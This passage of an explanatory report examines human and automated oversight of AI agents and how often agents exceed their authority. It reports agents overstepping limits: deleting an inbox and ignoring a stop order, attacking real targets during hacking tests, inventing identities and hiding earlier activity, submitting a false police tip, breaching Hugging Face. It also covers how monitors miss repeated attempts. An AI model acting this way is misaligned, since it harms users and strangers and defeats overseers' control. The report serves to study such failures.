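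Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention.

The same figures could reflect declining vigilance. Users who have seen hundreds of successful runs may stop checking because nothing bad has happened to them yet. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of the agent's steps uninterrupted.

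Users may interrupt an agent more often without overseeing it more. Someone who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt it. Interruptions would rise as users turned approvals off, even if they stepped in no more often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve more actions partly because the default settings require it.

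The reasons for interrupting support Anthropic's reading, at least for ordinary work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were evidently following the work, but the figures do not show whether they would notice a rare dangerous action. Claude itself also sorted the interruptions into these categories.

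Both readings may be partly right, since users could become better at spotting an agent that has misunderstood the task and worse at spotting a harmful command in a run that seems to be going well. To find out, researchers would have to count how many of the turns that nobody interrupted should have been interrupted. The August experiment cannot settle the matter because it tested people approving commands one at a time, rather than people watching a run they could interrupt.

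Human involvement also seems to be lower on more complex tasks. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because some tool calls were classified as having human involvement when they had none.

Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Oversight of difficult work therefore depends increasingly on the agent recognising when it needs help. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have improved only unevenly at recognising their own failures.

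### Missing flaws in finished work

People can also fail as overseers when they have plenty of time and only one piece of work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the other two it had a fault that the tests did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

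Participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at least 4 out of 5.

They had not simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the supplied tests.

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
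|---|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the fault, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants made about as many additional checks in the second round as in the first, but more of them understood the results.

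A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is suggestive at best.

The tasks were short and the researchers planted the faults. More importantly for comparing agents with chatbots, participants judged finished code, much as they would if a chatbot had written it. Their failure to catch plausible mistakes therefore does not come from agency itself. An agent makes the problem worse when its mistakes take effect before anyone looks, or when there is far more work to check.

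An agent leaves a record of its steps, which might make its mistakes easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket on the screen held only two.

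The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A complete list of steps is too long to read carefully, but a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

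The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. They took its plan as a reliable account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. The silent faults that *Looks Fine to Me* describes would get past anyone who relied on the tests. Relying on the plan is also risky, because an agent can present a sensible plan and then depart from it.

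Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the developers did not always use them. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Matching the amount of review to the stakes is sensible if the developer judges the stakes correctly, which is harder when the agent can affect things outside the prototype.

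### Replacing the reviewer with software

If people tire and software does not, one remedy is to let software do the reviewing. Anthropic has some evidence for this beyond the experiment with testers. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve its automated check, reducing the share of attacks missed from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic cautions that these are not the miss rates in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

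Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

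Automated review can also reduce the number of prompts, leaving people more attention for the rest. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7 percent of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. These figures do not measure whether users read the rarer prompts more carefully.

Neither a person nor an automated check can tell what a command like "python3 setup.py" will do by reading only the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A separate AI model reads a report of what changed, and Caper then either keeps the changes or reverses them and tells the agent why.

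Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on their own benchmark, which hides harmful behaviour inside the tools that a command uses. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3 percent with each of the others. Caper blocked only 1 percent of matching harmless tasks. The method works better for file changes than for emails or payments, because a trial run either sends the email or payment for real or does not show how the recipient will respond.

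An agent's persistence also makes oversight harder. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed. Users often want this, but each new attempt gives the check another chance to make a mistake. If an agent keeps trying to do something harmful and the check has an independent 7 percent chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent.

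Auto mode limits this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which reduces the chance to about 20 percent in the same example. But the decision then passes to a person who may not have been following the run, the situation Bainbridge warned about. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Setting limits and escalation conditions in advance

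Another approach is for people to exercise their judgement before the agent starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. The head would save little time if she had to approve every reply, but if she only reviewed the secretary's overall record occasionally, she might not discover a problem until after the harm was done.

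They propose that she write down, before the secretary starts work:

- what it is for, and which purposes take priority;
- what it may and may not do;
- which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- when it must stop and ask her.

She then inspects what the secretary did and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. She can still step in during a run, because the instructions specify when the secretary should call on her to do so.

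Its main advantage is that it can address harms that no single approval would reveal. Suppose the secretary declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, and most of them are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. The group leader might approve every refusal and still be dismayed to learn that her students had gone without supervision. An instruction to consult her before declining a third student in one week would alert her to the pattern.

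With this method, people also give their judgement before the run and in ordinary language, when they are better able to do so. But someone has to foresee the problem, and Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance. They expect regular inspection to fill the gaps. That inspection would come too late for the first few students. It could also fail in the ways *Looks Fine to Me* describes, since the group leader might look for the wrong thing in the record.

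The instructions must also affect what the agent does. One developer in the interview study complained that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes "go on a tangent". Software outside the model can reliably enforce a ban on deleting certain files, but upholding a commitment to mentoring students depends on the model's judgement. The agent may also escalate to someone who has not thought about the task for hours, so it needs to explain what has happened as well as ask for a decision.

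Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account, not a test of a working system. They conclude that organisations should delay using high-risk agents if developers cannot yet build ones that people can oversee in this way. They therefore avoid treating written instructions as proof of control, but they leave open how anyone would establish that the conditions had been met.

To check whether overseers are doing their job, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation could plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment did much the same with dangerous commands. Reviewers who miss errors could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The organisation could also choose reviewers who do not benefit when the work is approved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance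 and that employers could misuse the data. If alertness fades as quickly as *Looks Fine to Me* suggests, the organisation would have to plant errors often.

### Whether continuous action can satisfy Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong), to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene in the system's operation. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context in which people use it.

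These duties do not generally require a person to approve every action, so an agent that acts continuously does not automatically break them. Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is arguably in line with the article. They interpret the duty to look for unexpected performance as covering patterns across many actions, such as the secretary's refusals. But they leave open whether a particular agent complies, because that depends on its risks and use.

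The duty to make reversal possible is the hardest for an agent to meet. A recruiter can disregard a chatbot's advice to reject a candidate. If an agent has already sent the rejection, the recruiter can apologise and reopen the application, but the candidate may have accepted another job. The case for compliance would be much stronger if the agent acted freely only where people could undo its work. It could sort applications continuously but hold each rejection until a person had considered it.

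Making people aware of automation bias is harder in practice than on paper. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, but they still left the silent fault in place in 26 of 36 tasks in the first round. A warning on the screen, or an approval button that people press without reading, may therefore do little to make oversight effective.

Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on approval fatigue partly supports it. That evidence does not show that occasional monitoring is enough. Because Article 14 requires more oversight of more autonomous systems, a company that lets a high-risk agent run for longer without approval needs stronger limits, monitoring and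 means of intervention.

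## How often agents exceed their authority: tests and incidents

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something that its user or operator did not permit, even if no harm results. If someone asks an assistant which emails to delete and it deletes them, it has exceeded its authority even if every message was junk. The fewer actions people approve individually, the more they rely on agents to stay within their authority.

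People rarely list everything an agent must not do, so many of the limits are implied. For example, a user who asks only for a recommendation is implying that the agent should not act on it. Researchers measuring how often agents exceed their authority therefore have to decide in advance which actions count as overstepping.

### A benchmark built from real cases

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond a user's instructions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, turned each case into a task in a simulated workspace, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software.

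Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum, but does not authorize it to post there. In one run, an agent completed the task by finding the right fix, but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

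The main measure is

out-of-authorization rate = runs in which the agent took at least one listed action ÷ all runs

The workspace never blocked the listed actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. It could also ask a simulated user questions. The user refused any proposal to exceed the agent's authority but did not volunteer what its limits were. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who independently labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

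The researchers tested four models (GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3.

| Comparison | Out-of-authorization rate | Out-of-authorization rate |
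|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Would overstepping directly harm safety or privacy? | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | Malicious instructions: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Did the agent consult the user before finishing? | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Developers have worked hard to train models to resist malicious instructions, which may be why ordinary pressures, such as a vaguely worded request, led to more overstepping.

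Agents may have consulted the user more often on tasks where the limit of their authority was easy to notice, so the consulting itself may not have kept them within it. An agent that checked every step with the user would never overstep, but it would be little use. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) measures how often a safeguard wrongly holds up the work. In 56 of its 106 scenarios, the right decision is to proceed.

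Across the 24 configurations, task completion and overstepping were uncorrelated. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95 percent of tasks but had the lowest and highest rates of overstepping. Overstepping also varied somewhat by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 percent of runs in two of the harnesses and 19 percent in the third.

### What the one-in-five figure measures

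Zhang and colleagues started their tests from cases in which agents had already exceeded their authority, and they put some pressure on the agent in every task. An agent that overstepped in a fifth of these runs might do so far less often on a routine task such as renaming files. The data therefore do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority on one of them.

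The number of runs also makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 286 tasks are based on 44 cases that people noticed and wrote about in English, and some cases have many more variations than others. Other tasks can give very different results. *SteerBench-Work* cites a benchmark in which 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs crossed at least one boundary.

For the tasks it covers, though, 19.2 percent may be too low, because the judge counted only the actions listed for each task. An agent that overstepped only in other ways was scored as if it hadn't overstepped. Each run also had a five-minute limit, so the benchmark provides little evidence about agents that lose track of an instruction over several hours.

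The benchmark had no chatbot version of its tasks. A chatbot cannot post on a forum or delete an email, so its rate of overstepping on many of them would be zero by design, as it was in the bank experiment. The benchmark measures how often agents overstep under pressure, but not how much of that comes from agency.

### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how good new models are at hacking, for example by asking an agent to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In July 2026 it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for the code's approval,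 but a maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The published numbers allow a comparison by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine Mythos runs were not independent of one another. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. With so few separate episodes, 21 percent is a poor estimate of how often Mythos would do this again, even in the same test.

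The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the lack of filters.

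These conditions do not fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs the agent attacked real targets even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and using it to deceive strangers clearly went beyond that purpose. AISI cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

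Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

### A deleted inbox

Apart from tests, most of the evidence is individual incidents. An incident can show that something is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her instruction: "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting messages without waiting for her approval, apparently because the instruction was lost when the software condensed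 the growing history to fit the model's input.

Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Her message was only one more input to the model. She could not halt the harness from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The reply is weak evidence about whether the instruction had dropped out of the model's input, even though it seems to contradict that explanation. Her question put the rule back into the input, and a model can produce a fitting apology without any record of what its input contained when it started deleting.

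The case also shows how a small test can mislead. The test inbox was too small to expose the problem, so weeks of good behaviour there were weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a larger one. Yue said it was a "rookie mistake" to trust that record.

### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

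In one of the cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*) that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and was about a year old when the report came out. An agent does not need to be a frontier model to exceed its authority, since filling in a web form takes little skill. Anthropic was studying its own model and still took two months to find and report a false police tip, so other companies and individual users have probably missed some incidents altogether.

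### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that a real system met three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel adds that stopping this incident does not mean people can reliably control agents, especially more capable ones.

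The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The earlier *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the term only for systems that escape everyone's control. OpenAI and Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents, so the incident is evidence about the panel's kind of loss of control and only indirectly about the more severe kind.

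### Counting incidents from posts on X

The Guardian's August 2026 report on rising numbers of AI incidents drew on a count by the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with government funding. The observatory's method comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which searched the social network X for posts sharing screenshots or links that showed an AI system misbehaving. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

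| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned AI and a relevant word, with an image or a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers asked the first model to keep anything borderline and the second to be conservative. To check the second, two people scored 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus agreed with their joint scores at 0.77. Opus's scoring was therefore about as consistent as human scoring, but a misleading post could still lead to a wrong score. The researchers tried to filter out faked screenshots and exaggerated claims, but accept that some may remain.

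About three-quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) scored exactly 5. That score means that misbehaviour is a more likely explanation than ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

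The observatory counts any case with clear evidence suggesting "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) or related behaviour, which can include openly ignoring an instruction. Its total is therefore closer to a count of agents exceeding their authority than of systems that nobody could stop, although its name refers to loss of control. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm.

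### Whether incidents are becoming more common

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, almost a fivefold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and the number of negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold. Increased discussion of AI misbehaviour therefore cannot explain the whole increase.

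But the amount of talk about agents doesn't measure how much people use them. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents would have risen fivefold even if agents were no more likely to overstep on any one task. Nobody has published the total number of tasks, so the rate of incidents per task can't be calculated. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory accepts that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems.

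The observatory's count nearly doubled from 158 incidents in June to 306 in July, according to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina. This increase is less dramatic than the headlines suggested, because June was unusually low. July's figure was slightly below the 319 incidents that the original study found in the month to 12 March. The 30 days to 7 August did set a record of 11.3 incidents a day, up from the previous peak of 10.5 in March. OpenAI's disclosure and the AISI report both came out in that period, and the publicity may have prompted more people to post.

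It is hard to estimate the underlying rate from this count. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carried out 10 million tasks in July. The 306 incidents would then be one in every 33,000 tasks. But if only one incident in a thousand was posted on X, the true rate would be about 3 percent. An incident is counted only if someone notices it, thinks it worth sharing and posts evidence, and most people who do this are software developers. Office workers may never find out that their agents exceeded their authority.

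Other counts use different sources and definitions. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage, added 148 incidents from May to July. The observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. The totals differ mostly because the projects look for different kinds of incidents. Newspapers seldom report, for example, that an agent deleted a programmer's files.

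### Poor permissions or a badly behaved model

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) place more of the blame on the organisations responsible for these systems. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the Hugging Face incident was a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. They say developers who give a system a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce few rules should expect it to take harmful shortcuts. They think treating this as a technical mystery diverts attention from the companies' legal liability.

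Much of the evidence fits this explanation. AISI lists open internet access, misconfigured tasks and the lack of live monitoring among the causes of its own incident, and is now addressing all three. Yue's agent could not have deleted her email if she had given it read-only access to her inbox. The UN panel also accepts part of the argument. It said in its press release that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked.

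But poor permissions determine only what a system can do, so they can't explain why one model oversteps and another does not. Zhang and colleagues gave four models the same tasks and the same freedom to overstep, and the models did so at average rates ranging from 15.4 to 23.7 percent, even though every task could be completed without overstepping. In AISI's test, Mythos overstepped much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the shared accounts and files make that comparison less reliable.

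The two explanations are compatible but lead to different remedies. Tighter permissions would have prevented nearly every incident here, including those in which the model behaved badly, and organisations can introduce them now without waiting for better training. They help less when the task requires the permission that the agent misuses. For example, an assistant that deletes junk mail must be able to delete mail, so only its judgement keeps it from deleting the wrong messages.

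### What the same model could have done without agency

A test of whether agency mattered in these incidents is to imagine the same model in a non-agentic system.

| Incident | Closest non-agentic version | Could it have had the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted inbox | The model labels each message, and a simple program deletes those labelled as junk | Yes |
| False police tip | The model writes a tip, and a program submits it | Only if someone had connected the program to that website |
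| Gym waiting list | A chatbot suggests removing another member | Only if the user did it |
| Blog post about the maintainer | A chatbot drafts the post | Only if someone published it |
| Attempt to insert malicious code | A chatbot suggests each message and each change to the code | Only if someone carried out the whole plan |
| Hugging Face breach | A chatbot suggests each step of the intrusion | Only if someone carried out the whole plan |

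The incident with Yue's inbox is the weakest evidence that agency is the problem. A mail filter built on the same model could have deleted as many messages, because the damage required only access to the inbox and software that acted without asking. Agency still affected how the deletion happened, because the agent appears to have lost an instruction from a history that its own actions had made longer, whereas a filter can receive its full instructions with every message.

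The loop mattered much more in the last two cases, where the agents chose their own targets, saw what happened and adapted. In the UK test, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. No one could have programmed that response in advance without knowing what the challenge would be.

A person following a chatbot's suggestions could have done the same things, but would have had to choose to deceive the maintainer in each message. That would be misuse by a person rather than an agent exceeding its authority. The chatbot might also have refused to help, since models sometimes refuse in chat what they will do with tools. A careless person would have been less likely than a scrupulous one to stop the deception, just as the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But someone asked to create a false identity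 and lie to a stranger is much more likely to notice something wrong than someone approving a line of code.

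## Whether a highly capable system can stay non-agentic

The loop mattered most in the worst of these incidents, so very capable systems that work without one would be valuable. Holden Karnofsky's original proposal described how such a tool should behave but not how to build it. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have since proposed more detailed designs. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many limited systems and have people decide how to combine them. Bengio would build one system that explains and predicts, and would train it without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions.

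### Many services under human direction

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI is better pictured as a collection of services than as a single mind that pursues a goal. Developers build AI to perform particular tasks, and he expected this to continue until AI services together could perform almost any task, including developing new services, a result he called "comprehensive AI services". One service might translate far better than any person and do nothing else. If people needed a skill that no service had, they could use a development service to create a service that had it. The collection would be generally intelligent even if no single service was. Some services might be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

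Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains how people could run a large project this way. Suppose a city wants protection from floods:

1. Several competing models propose plans, such as a sea wall or restored wetlands, and other models look for flaws in them.
2. The city council compares the plans, with AI advice, and chooses one.
3. Specialised systems carry out parts of the plan, such as drawing the wall or ordering concrete, each with a set task, budget and authority.
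4. Other systems monitor the results, and the council revises the plan.

No system in this arrangement has the open-ended goal of preventing floods. Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he denies that high capability requires such a goal. A system that must finish a set task within a budget does better by using fewer resources. He also expects collusion between the systems to be rare, because some of them look for faults in others.

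The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests are evidence against relying on bounded tasks alone. An agent given the bounded task of finding one piece of protected data tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Drexler could fairly reply that his services would also have bounded authority, whereas the tested agents had open internet access. Much of the safety would then come from restricting access, which would also make an ordinary agent safer.

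Drexler acknowledges in his 2019 report that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, and that AI services could help people build dangerous agents. His design also slows the project, which has to wait whenever people need to compare plans.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's design is called Scientist AI. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop it, says agency depends on affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the proposal and suggested using the system for research, including on how to build even more capable AI safely.

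The fullest account of how it would work comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It has four stages:

1. Software relabels the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain source made a certain claim.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for those records.
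3. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, given all the data, and uses these estimates to answer questions.
4. Separate code releases the answer or withholds it.

For example, the Flat Earth Society said on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The relabelled data would record that the society said so. The Explainer would have to include the claim among the possible explanations for the statement, perhaps alongside the idea that the society's members distrust astronomers. The Predictor should then give the claim a very low probability because it fits badly with the rest of the data.

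An ordinary language model first learns to continue text as a person might. People write about wanting to survive and to get their way, so the model may learn to produce text that expresses those desires. In Scientist AI, a person's plea not to die is evidence about that person, and the Predictor is trained to explain the plea rather than imitate it.

The Predictor's training also doesn't depend on the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and his co-authors call consequence invariance. A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter, but the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so no answer can get it a better rating. People may add later events to the data, but only for a new round of training.

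The code in the fourth stage does consider consequences. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, then compares the two on a log-odds scale. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent. The increase is

ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 2.3

If the designers had set the limit at 1, the code would withhold the answer. This assumes that silence is the safer choice, which would not be true of a system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is getting worse.

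### What LawZero has shown so far

The central result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible untrained Predictors are grouped by similar training error. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If *C* were a million, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

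The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that *C* is limited. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects, but they acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which the system would be safe, but does not establish that the condition holds.

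Their case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm on a large scale, it might have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. It is so tiny because it assumes independence, which the theorem does not. If one Predictor in 1,000 had learned an incorrect concept of psychological harm and therefore missed every dangerous reply, the share would be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and his co-authors expect broad mistakes to show up as higher training error, but a mistake about one rare kind of harm might hardly raise it.

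The argument covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Designers must also specify which harms to prevent. The paper concedes that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

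The paper reports no trained system and no experiments. LawZero has run experiments on ordinary language models, in which researchers altered a model's internal processing of one sentence and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. One kind of alteration was dropout, which developers sometimes use during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That would make existing models harder to test, but it is not evidence about Scientist AI.

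Evidence about the design may come soon. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the Canadian and German governments have given LawZero CAN$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to estimate whether the actions of agents such as Claude and Gemini could cause harm, and to block the riskiest. Even if they work, they will be non-agentic systems that supervise agents rather than replace them.

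### Whether agents work and learn better

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete non-agentic systems because they are worth more to their users and learn better.

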